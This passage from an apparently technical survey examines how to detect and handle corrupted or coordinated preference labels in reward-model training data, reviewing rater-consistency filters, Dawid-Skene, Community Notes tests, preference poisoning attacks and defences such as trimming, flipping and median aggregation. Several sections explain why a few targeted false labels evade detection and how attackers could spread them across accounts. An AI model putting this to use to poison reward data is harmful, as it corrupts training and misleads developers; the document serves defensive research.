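Ghafouri and colleagues then examined what happens when a project removes inconsistent raters from PluriHarms. For this they used a different measure, based on broad themes such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores

They split the raters at the median consistency and report that removing the less consistent half flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that a filter can change the content of the data considerably, but the figure is hard to verify. The appendix describes a simulation that drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, 17 verdicts flipped when the raters came only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they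 came only from the less consistent half. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%.

The paper also states that filtering moved average ratings by about 13 points, but that number is the difference between the two halves' averages. The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing one would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

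Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive. Another explanation is that the measure penalises raters who judge by severity rather than theme. Suppose every theme has the same mix of mild and severe prompts. A rater who gives all mild prompts 10 and all severe ones 90 has a ratio of about 1, which the researchers interpret as weak or absent preferences. A rater who gives every privacy prompt 10 and every self-harm prompt 90 has a ratio of 0, despite ignoring severity. The filter may therefore have removed some careful raters who were also more permissive.

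The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model. Before applying such a filter, an analyst should compare the average judgments of the people it would remove with those of the people it would keep. A large gap means the filter may be removing a point of view along with the noise.

### One target or everything

Measuring a cluster's agreement with the majority on each topic can reveal steering that its overall agreement rate hides. Suppose 20 raters have given 500 labels, 50 of them on one topic. They agree with the majority on 80% of the other labels but on only 10% of those about the topic. Their overall agreement is 73%, which looks unremarkable, but they agree on only 5 of the 50 labels about the topic, where ordinary raters would agree on about 40.

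An analyst who searches 40 topics at a 5% significance level should expect about two false alarms, and so should confirm any finding on new labels. Honest people can also differ from the majority on a single topic. Members of a religious community, for instance, may judge answers about their faith differently but otherwise agree with the majority.

A more direct test separates the suspected motive from the stated taste. If the raters at 60 and 61 claim to like long answers, the reviewer can give them pairs in which the suspected developer's chatbot wrote the shorter one. Raters who really prefer long answers should choose the other chatbot's answer, whereas accounts that promote the developer's chatbot should still choose its answer. Attackers who recognise the test can pass it by voting against the developer's chatbot a few times, so the test pairs should look like ordinary work.

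### Timing, accounts and reasons

Accounts that opened together, share payment details or label the same pairs in the same order are more suspicious than accounts that merely agree. They are best compared with other raters from the same vendor and shift, who may share an office network and receive work in the same batches. Such raters also provide less evidence than their number suggests. By the formula for shared conditions, 20 raters with a correlation of 0.1 count as about seven independent ones.

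The absence of such links proves little, since 100 scripted votes got past the bot checks on a live leaderboard, as described earlier. Very fast work can also come from either a script or a rater in a hurry. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend reviewing unusually fast labels. They also recommend realistic time limits, because pressure encourages shortcuts.

Written reasons help if the reviewer checks them against the answers. A reason that identifies a real mistake is more convincing than general praise, and near-identical wording across accounts suggests a common author. But a language model can easily write varied, plausible reasons, so good reasons are weak evidence of honesty. Interviews are harder to fake and can also show that a group has read the instructions differently. For the most important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters.

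These clues become persuasive when combined, provided they are independent. Suppose one unusual cluster in ten is coordinated, and a finding is four times as likely for coordinated accounts as for honest raters. That finding raises the chance of coordination from 10% to 31%, and a second, equally strong and independent finding raises it to 64%. If both findings have the same cause, such as a shared office, the chance should stay near 31%. Removing the cluster would then exclude honest raters more often than it would stop an attack. A reversible treatment, such as a separate reward model for the group, is safer while the review continues.

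## How much corruption detection catches

Researchers test detection methods by corrupting some raters or labels on purpose and checking whether the methods find them. Several methods are good at identifying raters who ignore quality, but defences have done far worse against a small number of labels that all push towards one target. None of the studies below tested medoid-based or trimmed clustering, so they show only how hard each kind of corruption is to find.

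### Random, constant and partisan raters

The largest test used Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X. Contributors write short notes on misleading posts, and other contributors rate whether the notes are helpful. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, modelled 45 million of these ratings as

rating = μ + α_i + ρ_i β_j + γ_i δ_j + noise

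Here μ is the average rating, α_i is the generosity of rater i, and β_j is the quality of note j. The product γ_i δ_j is high when the rater and the note lean the same way politically. The new part is ρ_i, the rater's sensitivity to quality, which X's algorithm in effect sets to 1 for everyone. The method estimates ρ_i by subtracting the effects of generosity and politics from a rater's ratings and measuring how steeply the remainder rises with the estimated quality of the notes. A penalty pulls the estimate towards 1 when the ratings provide little information about it.

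The researchers randomly chose some of the 172,780 raters with at least 50 ratings and replaced their ratings. A third of the chosen raters now voted by politics, a third voted at random, and a third always voted "helpful". The table shows how well ρ separated the chosen raters from the others, averaged over ten repeats. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen honest rater has a higher ρ than a randomly chosen corrupted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

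| Corrupted raters | Share of active raters | AUC | Mean ρ, corrupted | Mean ρ, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.960 | 0.475 | 1.001 |
| 5,000 | 2.9% | 0.959 | 0.480 | 1.006 |
| 20,000 | 12% | 0.962 | 0.495 | 1.026 |
| 50,000 | 29% | 0.965 | 0.530 | 1.065 |
| 100,000 | 58% | 0.968 | 0.615 | 1.123 |

The separation holds even when most active raters are corrupted, probably because the corrupted raters don't agree on an alternative idea of quality. Random votes cancel out, and the model attributes constant votes to generosity and partisan votes to politics.

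Most flags can be wrong even with an AUC of 0.96. In the uncorrupted data, 1% of all raters had a ρ below about 0.48, which is also the average for the 1,000 corrupted raters. Flagging everyone below 0.48 would catch about 500 corrupted raters, if half of them fall below their average, but also roughly 1,700 active raters whose labels were not corrupted. Fewer than a quarter of the flags would be right. Some of the 1,700 may be careless, though, since nobody knows how many bad raters the original data contained.

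The test also left out raters with few ratings, who are the hardest cases. Goyal and colleagues split each rater's ratings in half at random and estimated a simple version of the sensitivity from each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.89 for raters with 500 or more ratings, 0.50 for those with 50 to 100, and 0.33 for those with 20 to 50. A rater with 25 labels, the estimated average in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, would be in the group with the least reliable estimates.

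In a second test, the researchers kept the real pattern of who rated which note but simulated the ratings, so they knew each note's true quality. The test included all 412,381 raters with more than ten ratings. The AUC was 0.949 with 10% bad raters and 0.967 with 50%. With half the raters bad, the error in estimated note quality was 0.204, compared with 0.324 when every rater had equal influence. The simulated ratings came from nearly the same model that the method fits, which makes this a favourable test.

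Statisticians often give more weight to raters whose ratings a model predicts well. On the real data, this gave the most weight to the most partisan raters, because politics alone predicted their votes. Someone who always votes "helpful" is just as predictable, so rater scores based only on consistency would fail to catch two of the three kinds of bad rater in this test.

### Raters with known error patterns

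Dawid-Skene, a model from 1979, estimates each rater's errors without knowing the right answers. It describes a rater by a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each possible label for each possible true answer. A typical run starts from the majority vote and alternates two steps:

1. Estimate each rater's confusion matrix by comparing their labels with the current answers.
2. Recalculate the answers, giving each label the weight that its rater's matrix justifies.

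For a choice between A and B with no prior reason to favour either, the second step uses

odds that A is right = product over raters of P(rater's label if A is right) / P(rater's label if B is right)

If a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses A and two raters who are right 60% of the time choose B, the odds are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1 for A, so the good rater outvotes the other two. A rater who tosses a coin contributes a factor of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. So does a rater who always chooses A, because that label is equally likely whichever answer is right. A rater who reverses the scale is useful, because their vote for B counts as evidence for A.

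*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested a related model on 1,000 invented comparisons labelled by two simulated people and two simulated AI judges, then added a rater who always chose A. The estimated matrix for that rater showed A as certain whatever the true answer was. Adding the rater barely changed the average uncertainty about the comparisons, and the error in the expert's estimated matrix fell from 0.065 to 0.048.

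This was one rater with a long record, and the paper gives no detection rate. A rater who always chooses A is also easy to notice without a model. If a project shows the answers in random order, an honest rater would choose the first answer all ten times in only about one of every 1,000 sets of ten comparisons.

Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, randomised far more of the data.

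 20 laypeople had labelled photographs of animals that are easy to confuse, with about five labels per photograph. The researchers replaced all the labels of up to half these people with random ones and tried to recover the true species. They compared Dawid-Skene with item response models, which come from the study of exams. In the simplest of these,

P(person j labels photograph i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability of j − difficulty of i))

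All the methods worked with a few random annotators, and their advantage over a majority vote grew with the number of random annotators. Dawid-Skene generally did better than the item response models when few annotators were random, and worse when many were. The test measured how well each method recovered the labels, not the share of random annotators it would catch.

Preference labels are harder for such methods in two ways. First, a random choice between two answers agrees with any annotator half the time, so random labels are harder to detect. With 15 species, a random label was right only about 7% of the time, compared with an average of about 66% for the annotators' own labels. Second, preference annotators usually have fewer labels each than the species annotators, who had about 2,600.

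Dawid-Skene also needs several labels per item. Wullschleger and colleagues found that it did slightly worse than a majority vote on an image dataset with three labels per picture. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the model has no other labels of the same pair to compare it with.

The assumption of one right answer is a deeper problem. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that someone with a low ability estimate may hold a valid minority view. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much the results depend on whose view sets the standard. Three experts and five crowdworkers had judged summaries, and the researchers used a model to predict each person's choices from everyone else's. Using only the human labels, the model predicted 69% of the crowdworkers' choices and 44% of the experts'. When the researchers added an AI judge and left the human labels unchanged,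 the model predicted 42% of the crowdworkers' choices and 65% of the experts'.

### Coordinated raters with good records

Goyal and colleagues also simulated 100 groups of raters who try to bury good notes from the other political side. Each group contained 10 to 80 real raters with at least 50 ratings each, and gave the lowest rating to as many notes as it had members. The researchers measured how far the targeted notes moved, in standard deviations of note quality, and averaged the squared distances.

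| Raters per group | Equal influence | Influence by ρ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 29% |
| 40 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 39% |
| 80 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31% |

Squaring exaggerates the protection. With groups of 80, the typical shift fell by 17%, from 0.57 to 0.48 standard deviations. The attackers had gained influence through their ordinary ratings, which they then used on the targets. The paper gives no AUC for these attackers, so it's unclear how many a cut-off on ρ would have caught.

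### A few labels towards one target

The hardest corruption to detect is a small number of labels falsified for the same purpose. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed labels so that a reward model would score target outputs above or below the alternatives. In a safety test on a seven-billion-parameter language model, the attack succeeded nearly every time with 0.3% of the labels changed. By comparison, randomly flipping 10% of labels in *Learning Where It Matters* lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

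The researchers then tried several defences. Spectral outlier removal represents each comparison as a list of numbers, finds the direction in which the comparisons vary most, and removes those furthest out along it. Loss-based removal trains a reward model, discards the labels that fit it worst, and trains again. ALIBI adds random noise to the labels and corrects for it statistically, which limits the influence of any single label but doesn't identify bad ones.

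| Setting | Spectral removal | Loss-based removal | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model safety, 0.3% of labels changed | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Simulated robots, up to 10% | Little effect in most cases | Little effect in most cases | Clear help in two of three tasks |
| Atari games, up to 10% | Generally ineffective | Limited help | Limited help |
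| Product recommendations, 10% | Little effect | Little effect | Success fell from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion |

Loss-based removal failed even though it was given the number of changed labels, which would be unknown in a real project. It could discard one and a half times that number, or 0.45% of the data in the language-model test. About a quarter of the HH-RLHF comparisons described earlier had negative margins. If the safety data were similar, they would contain more than 50 poorly fitting labels for each one the method could discard.

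Spectral removal may have failed partly because of how the researchers represented the text. They joined the embeddings of the two outputs end to end, with the preferred one first. These combined vectors probably vary most by topic, because both outputs usually share the same topic. Subtracting one embedding from the other would remove much of the topic, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Why these labels are hard to separate

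Suppose a set of 10,000 labels contains 60 comparisons between an answer that recommends a certain company and one that doesn't. Honest raters split 30 to 30. If someone flips 20 of the labels against the company, which is 0.2% of the whole set, the count becomes 50 to 10 and the best-fitting score difference rises from 0 to 1.61 in the company's favour.

Each false label is plausible, since half of honest raters would have made the same choice. It also fits the new model well. A label for the company, honest or false, now adds 0.18 to the training loss, while each of the ten remaining labels against it adds 1.79. Removing the labels with the highest loss would discard the honest labels against the company first and make the bias worse.

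The usual accuracy check would not reveal the change either. Honest raters are still evenly split on new comparisons of this kind, so the model's predictions match their choices half the time, as before. Wu and colleagues found only small drops in test accuracy across the robot, game and recommendation tasks.

The false labels do harm because they all favour the company, a pattern that can't be seen in any single label. Clustering the comparisons by embedding differences would probably put the 20 false labels with the 30 honest ones that favour the company. Clustering the raters would not help much if one person with 500 labels gave all 20 false ones, because their Hamming distance from any other rater would change by at most 0.04, less than the ordinary spread of 0.044 in the earlier example of nine raters. A separate check of this topic would show that the rater always sided with the company,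 but an honest admirer of the company would do the same. If 20 raters gave one false label each, no individual record would show a pattern.

Dawid-Skene can also miss targeted corruption, because it assumes that a rater makes the same kinds of error on every topic. A rater who is right on 95% of 490 ordinary labels and wrong on ten targeted ones would still appear 93% accurate.

A project can make such attacks harder by limiting how much each person labels. Wu and colleagues point out that the safety dataset they used has about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators. If the work were divided evenly, corrupting 0.3% of the data would take about a fifth of one annotator's share. In a pool of 6,400 raters, it would take about 19 accounts submitting only corrupted labels. But smaller shares also leave less evidence about each rater, which makes careless raters harder to detect.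 Wu and colleagues also recommend collecting many labels for each pair, which would give methods such as Dawid-Skene more to compare.

### What this implies for medoids and trimming

The Community Notes results support accounting for differences in taste before judging a rater's reliability, which is one part of the clustering approach. They don't show that discrete groups would work as well as a continuous political scale. Raters may also share more of a standard for whether a factual note is helpful than for which chatbot answer is better.

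A rough calculation suggests how well k-medoids could detect raters who answer at random. Suppose like-minded raters have true distances of about 0.32 from their medoid, with a spread of 0.044, and random raters have a distance of 0.50. If the medoid is correct, ranking raters by distance would give an AUC of about 0.79 with ten pairs shared with the medoid, 0.89 with 25, 0.95 with 50 and 0.99 with 100. The raters in this calculation are invented, and large projects rarely have enough overlap between raters and the medoid to reach these figures.

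Trimming would help keep distant raters from distorting the medoid, but it wouldn't add information about raters with few labels. Spectral removal and trimming are less promising against a few targeted labels, because both discard points that lie far from the rest, and plausible false labels may not. Clustering raters separately on each topic might do better if the same people gave many of the false labels, but the studies above don't test this.

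### An experiment that would test clustering directly

There appears to be no published test of medoid-based or trimmed clustering as a detector of bad labels on language-model preference data. A useful experiment would start from a dataset with anonymous rater identifiers, several judgments per pair and a group of raters whose honest minority view is already known. The researchers would corrupt some of the other raters in four ways, each in a separate run:

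- coin tosses on some or all pairs
- a reversed scale
- false labels on one topic, all from a few raters
- the same false labels, spread thinly over many raters

The share of corrupted labels should range from 0.3%, where the defences failed in the language-model test, to perhaps 20%. Separate results for raters with about 25, 100 and 500 labels would show how many labels per rater each method needs.

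On each version of the data, the researchers would compare k-means, k-medoids and trimmed versions of both with simpler methods, such as distance from the majority, Dawid-Skene, loss-based removal and R3M. They would have to choose the number of clusters, the trimmed share and the cut-offs without knowing which labels were false. Otherwise the test would give the same kind of advantage that loss-based removal had in the study by Wu and colleagues.

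The main result should be the share of corrupted raters or labels that each method catches when it wrongly flags 1% or 5% of honest ones. With 100 corrupted raters, a detection rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The researchers should report false flags on the known minority separately, because a method could have a low rate of false flags overall and still flag most of a small group. Experts would also need to check some of the flagged raters whose labels the researchers had not corrupted, since the original data will contain some careless raters.

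Finally, the researchers should retrain the reward model without the flagged labels and measure whether the targeted answers still score too high. A method might find most of the false labels but miss enough to keep the model biased, or remove so much honest dissent that the bias grows. Rules for corrupting labels are also more regular than human behaviour, so a smaller follow-up could pay volunteers to label in a hurry or to promote a harmless target, such as answers that mention a particular fruit.

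## Removing, correcting or down-weighting flagged labels

An analyst can remove flagged labels, flip them, give them less weight, have people relabel them, or keep them and train a separate reward model for the group that gave them. The right choice depends on why the labels are unusual.

### What each treatment assumes

Suppose 100 raters judge the same pair, with 60 choosing A and 40 choosing B, and a detector flags 20 of the labels for B. The table shows how each treatment changes the count and a fitted model's predicted share of people who prefer A.

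| Treatment | A to B | Expected share for A | Assumption about the flagged labels | Cost if they were honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 to 40 | 60% | They are honest | None |
| Half weight | 60 to 30 | 67% | They are partly reliable | The view counts for less |
| Replacement by new raters | 72 to 28 | 72% | They are mistakes that others wouldn't repeat | Majority votes replace most of them |
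| Removal | 60 to 20 | 75% | They carry no information | The view loses 20 votes |
| Flipping | 80 to 20 | 80% | They state the opposite of what the raters meant | 20 votes count for the other side |
| Separate model | 60 to 20 in the main model | 75% | They reflect a taste that the group shares | The main model loses the view |

Flipping a label moves the gap between the vote counts for the two responses twice as far as removing it does. Flipping is therefore the best treatment when a rater has read the scale backwards and the worst when a rater honestly holds a minority view. It makes sense only with separate evidence of a reversal, such as a rater choosing the wrong response on nearly every pair with a trusted label.

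Removal is suitable for careless raters only if the analyst removes all their labels. If the 20 flagged labels for B were chosen at random, about 20 other random labels went to A and were not flagged. The careful raters then split 40 to 20, or 67% for A. Removing only the flagged labels leaves a split of 60 to 20, which overstates the preference for A at 75%.

Relabelling has a similar problem. If the flagged labels were honest, 12 of 20 new raters would choose A, so replacing the old labels shifts the result even though nothing was wrong with them. Adding the new labels to the old ones gives 72 to 48, which is still 60% for A. Showing the pair to the original rater again, without the earlier answer, is a better way to find slips because it doesn't bring in anyone else's taste.

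A separate reward model preserves a minority view in full, for instance the view of a group found by the likelihood-based method described earlier. But 20 raters with 25 labels each supply only 500 labels, which may be too few to train the model well. If the group turns out to be a coordinated attack, the project will have trained a model that rewards what the attackers wanted, so nobody should use it before the review is finished.

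### Removal and flipping in PrefCleanBench

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. None of the methods in their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, clusters raters or labels. For each cleaned dataset, they trained the language model Llama 3 (eight billion parameters) to imitate the preferred answers, then applied direct preference optimisation. They scored the resulting answers with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning.

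The table gives the average scores for the methods that use a judge or reward models to look for wrong labels. The committee consists of six public reward models, each of which rejects a label if it scores the other answer higher. The "lowest margins" come from eight reward models trained on the dataset itself.

| Labels treated | Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
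| None | None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Rejected by most of the committee | Removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Rejected by most of the committee | Flipped | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Rejected by the whole committee | Removed | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Rejected by the whole committee | Flipped | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Lowest margins | Removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
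| Lowest margins | Flipped | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Rejected by GPT-4o | Removed | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Rejected by GPT-4o | Flipped | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing the labels that most of the committee rejected gave the best score on every dataset. Flipping the same labels also helped on HH-RLHF, but halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF.

Yeh and Li argue that flipping labels fixes only one kind of fault. They read 50 flagged and 50 retained comparisons from HelpSteer2 and found that many of the flagged ones had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions that supplied no product data. Neither answer to such a prompt is worth learning from, so reversing the label doesn't help. Some flagged labels were correct, and flipping made them wrong.

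The scores don't prove that the removed labels were bad, though. The labels rejected by the whole committee are a subset of those rejected by a majority. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the unanimously rejected labels cut the score to 3.27, while removing all the majority-rejected labels raised it to 8.48. This would be hard to explain if the rejected labels were simply wrong.

A filter that ignored the labels also raised the score, to 6.72 on HH-RLHF and 7.03 on PKU-SafeRLHF. It kept the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags, which the researchers used as a measure of complexity. Some of the benefit of cleaning may therefore come from better prompts or from a smaller dataset. The main comparisons don't include a dataset with the same amount of data removed at random, which would have helped to separate these effects.

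Small differences in the table probably mean little. When Yeh and Li removed the 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of HH-RLHF labels with the lowest margins, the scores were 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06, with no clear trend. The gains from majority removal on UltraFeedback (0.14) and HelpSteer2 (0.33) are smaller than the 0.40 range of these scores. For the margin-based methods, the table shows the best score across the four shares, which slightly overstates their performance.

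Majority removal did raise the average score in most cases when other training algorithms or base models were used. It did so in 26 of 28 cases with seven other algorithms and in 11 of 16 with four other base models, including all eight on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Yeh and Li acknowledge that their benchmark can't measure how many bad labels a method finds or how many good ones it flags, because nobody knows which labels are wrong.

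### Why flipping helped in RLTHF

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, got a better result from flipping. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF's human labels and flipped the 25% of labels to which it gave negative margins. They then used direct preference optimisation to train a three-billion-parameter language model on the labels from either before or after flipping. According to an AI judge, the trained model's answers beat those it gave before this training 51.0% of the time with the original labels and 55.7% with the flipped ones. On Reddit summaries, flipping 20% of labels raised the win rate from 59.4% to 60.2%, a gain that could be chance with 4,000 test prompts.

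This experiment did not test removing the labels, so it shows only that flipping them can work better than leaving them unchanged. Yeh and Li found the same on HH-RLHF when they flipped the labels their committee rejected.

The results conflict on flipping labels. The closest match in PrefCleanBench to Xu and colleagues' method is flipping the labels with the lowest margins, which lowered the HH-RLHF score from 6.00 to 5.25. The studies used different language models, measures of success and rules for how many labels to flip. Yeh and Li also first trained their model to imitate the preferred answers in the cleaned data, so flipping a label changed which answer it copied, whereas Xu and colleagues appear to have started both versions from the same model. Neither study shows which of these differences matters.

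### Relabelling the doubtful cases

Xu and colleagues flipped those labels to prepare a test of relabelling. In their method, a language model first labels every comparison, then a reward model trained on those labels ranks the comparisons by margin. The method automatically flips the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly and sends a batch of other low-margin comparisons to people for labelling. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on comparisons whose margins are high enough to trust. The cycle then repeats.

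A reward model trained on GPT-4o's initial labels for HH-RLHF was 74.7% accurate. Having people relabel a selected 6% of the comparisons raised accuracy to 89.6%. Having them relabel the same number of randomly chosen comparisons achieved about a sixteenth of that gain.

The method needed human labels to improve accuracy substantially. In a version that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of correcting the dataset with a model trained on it raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%. Five rounds that also used human labels raised it to 87.7%.

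This test used the flipped HH-RLHF labels in place of human raters. A reward model had already made those labels more consistent, and the test did not simulate fatigue or disagreement over close pairs. Real raters would probably produce smaller gains, especially since careful people often disagree on low-margin comparisons.

### One signed weight per rater

The 2026 method of Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, replaces the choice between trusting, ignoring and flipping a rater with a single number. It adds a trust value α_k for rater k to the Bradley-Terry formula:

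P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−α_k(r_A − r_B))

A label then pulls on the score difference with a strength of α_k times one minus the probability of that label. Suppose A's score is 1.39 higher than B's and a rater chooses B. With a trust value α_k of 1, the label pulls towards B with a strength of 0.80. With a trust value of 0.25, the strength is only 0.15. With a trust value of −1, the label counts as evidence for A and pulls towards A with a strength of 0.20.

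Training adjusts the trust values and the reward model together. A rater's trust value rises when their labels agree with the reward model's current scores and falls, eventually below zero, when they contradict them. The method limits trust values to between −1 and 1 and further reduces the influence of raters whose values are near zero. Raters don't need to judge the same pairs, because the shared reward model connects their labels.

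This also works for raters who are careless only some of the time. If a rater chooses at random on 20% of pairs, the trust value that best fits their choices on close pairs is about 0.8.

Reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels alone can't show whether three raters are right and one is reversed, or the other way round. Hosseini and colleagues settle this by starting all scores at zero and all trust values equal, so that the first training steps follow the majority.

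In simulations with 256 labels per rater, the method worked in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one reversed rater, and failed in all 200 runs with one reliable rater and three reversed. Starting from large random scores instead cut the success rate with three reliable raters to 36%. Across every mixture of ten raters, each reliable, random or reversed, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones.

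The researchers also used the method to train simulated robots. In one task with three reliable raters and one reversed rater, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% when it learned from the true reward and almost never with ordinary preference training. In a walking task with two reliable raters, two random ones and one reversed, the robot earned about 950 points. A version that used a Dawid-Skene error model levelled off near 850 and then fell to about 700 late in training.

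All the raters were simulated, and the reliable ones had the same preferences. The robot tests used groups of four or five raters. In a real pool, the method could assign negative trust values to a minority who prefer short answers when most people prefer long ones. It would then treat their honest labels as evidence for long answers, which is worse than ignoring them. Fitting the trust values separately within each group of raters with similar preferences would reduce this risk.

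Like Dawid-Skene, a single trust value per rater misses a rater who steers labels on only one topic. Because most of that rater's labels are honest, the few false ones would keep almost their full weight.

### Limiting the damage without finding the bad labels

Another defence reduces the harm that false labels could do, without trying to identify them. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, start from a property of direct preference optimisation with a simple model, whose preferences depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. Flipping a label changes that label's contribution to each training step by a vector of fixed length, whatever the model has learned so far:

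impact = β ‖φ_A − φ_B‖

Here φ_A and φ_B are the features of the two answers, and β is a setting of the training method. An analyst can therefore calculate how much harm each label could do before training begins. Hard trimming removes the K comparisons with the greatest impact. Soft trimming keeps them but reduces their weight, giving the least weight to those with the greatest impact.

This method discards the comparisons whose answers differ most, whereas trimmed k-means removes points that fit badly. A comparison's impact is the same whichever answer the label favours, so it does not show whether the label is wrong.

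If an attacker flips at most K of N labels, the flips that survive hard trimming can change the average training step by at most

K × (largest remaining impact) / (N − K)

Losing honest comparisons adds further error. The guarantee also holds only if K is at least the true number of flips, which a project rarely knows. Setting K too high discards more good data than necessary.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 comparisons from SHP after flipping 30% of them. They measured how far the trained model diverged from one trained on the unaltered labels, with 0 meaning no difference. When they flipped the comparisons with the greatest impact, the divergence was 0.155 with ordinary training, 0.064 with soft trimming and 0.018 with hard trimming. This is an ideal case for the defence, since hard trimming removes the same comparisons that the attack flips.

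Hard trimming helped much less against an attack aimed at a chosen outcome. Ordinary training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model gave a divergence of 0.130, and adding hard trimming lowered it to 0.118. On three datasets, trimming plus the penalty beat ordinary training when 20% to 30% of labels were false, but with fewer false labels it could do more harm than the attack. A team that expects a few hundred targeted labels in a large dataset would gain little from this combination.

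### Taking a median of raters

The reward model can also keep every rater but limit what each can gain by lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) fits a set of feature weights to each rater's labels, then takes the median of each weight across raters. The method accounts for uncertainty in each fit by choosing the behaviour that does best under the least favourable plausible medians.

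Suppose five raters have true weights for answer length of 1, 2, 3, 11 and 12. The mean is 5.8 and the median is 3. If the last rater exaggerates and labels as if the weight were 100, the mean rises to 23.4, but the median stays at 3. The rater gains nothing by exaggerating here because their true weight was already above the median.

With a limited number of labels, errors in the fitted weights can still create an opening. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the most a rater can gain by misreporting is proportional to

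κ √((d + ln(k/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of labels per rater, d the number of features and k the number of raters. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and κ is larger if the rater's pairs give little information about some features. Quadrupling the number of labels per rater roughly halves the possible gain.

Protection against lying reduces welfare, which the paper measures as the average benefit to all raters. In the worst case, a method that removes every incentive to lie achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of raters.

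The median method is not bound by this limit because it removes the incentive only approximately, and because the proof assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently. Its loss has two parts. The first reflects the gap between the median and the mean, and shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second, ignoring smaller terms, is proportional to k√(d/n) for k raters, d features and n labels per rater, so it grows with the number of raters unless each gives many more labels. With 100 raters and 20 features, keeping √(d/n) at 1/k takes 200,000 labels from each rater. The bound may be far too pessimistic, but it doesn't show that the loss would be small in projects with 25 labels per rater.

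The harm can also fall mostly on minorities. If 60% of raters give some feature a weight of 0 and 40% give it a weight of 10, the mean is 4 but the median is 0. Using the median therefore ignores the preference of the 40%, even though they were all honest.

### When the mean is more robust

Peng, Li and colleagues found that plain averaging can withstand false labels better than robust averaging, the opposite of what most work on robust averaging would predict. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024), they studied image classifiers trained across ten computers. Each computer holds part of the data and repeatedly sends a proposed change to the model to a central server, which combines the ten proposals. One computer has false labels but otherwise follows the rules.

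They compared the plain mean with four robust alternatives. One of these, LFighter, clusters the proposals and discards the smaller, denser cluster as suspect, so it closely resembles the methods for finding coordinated raters.

The result depended on how much the data differed between honest computers. When these computers held similar mixtures of images, the robust methods beat the mean in a simple test on handwritten digits, and most methods did about equally well with neural networks. When each computer held images of only one class, the mean did best in every such test the researchers describe. A robust method is likely to treat an unusual but honest computer as suspect, and here that computer may be the only one with images of a certain digit.

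The theory makes the conditions precise. Let δ be the share of computers with false labels, A the furthest that false labels can push a proposal from the honest average, and ξ the furthest that any honest proposal lies from it. After long training, the error bounds are proportional to

mean: δ² A²

robust method: ρ² ξ²

where ρ measures how closely the robust method tracks the honest average. The mean therefore has the advantage when false labels can do only limited damage and honest participants differ at least as much as that damage. If A and ξ are about equal and 10% of computers have false labels, the bound for a trimmed mean is about 1.6 times the bound for the plain mean, leaving out constants. At 30%, it is about 6 times as large. These figures compare guarantees, and the actual errors may differ less.

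Preference data can meet both conditions, because each label has limited influence on the scores and raters often differ in their tastes or topics. This suggests that when the pool is very mixed, pooling and averaging the labels may be safer than discarding unusual raters. This argument doesn't apply to averages of fitted weights, as the example of the rater who exaggerated to 100 shows.

Peng and colleagues measured overall error, however, so the result doesn't make the mean safe against targeted steering.

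### Checking the cleaned data

Removing, correcting or down-weighting flagged labels can raise a benchmark score for reasons unrelated to bad labels, so a project should test its whole cleaning procedure before using the result.

The first test is to add known corruption to a copy of the dataset, as in the experiment proposed earlier, and retrain the reward model after cleaning. If the model's accuracy on trusted pairs is 72% without the added corruption, 68% with it and 71% after cleaning, the procedure has recovered three quarters of the lost accuracy. Running the procedure on the original data as well shows how much accuracy it loses when no corruption has been added.

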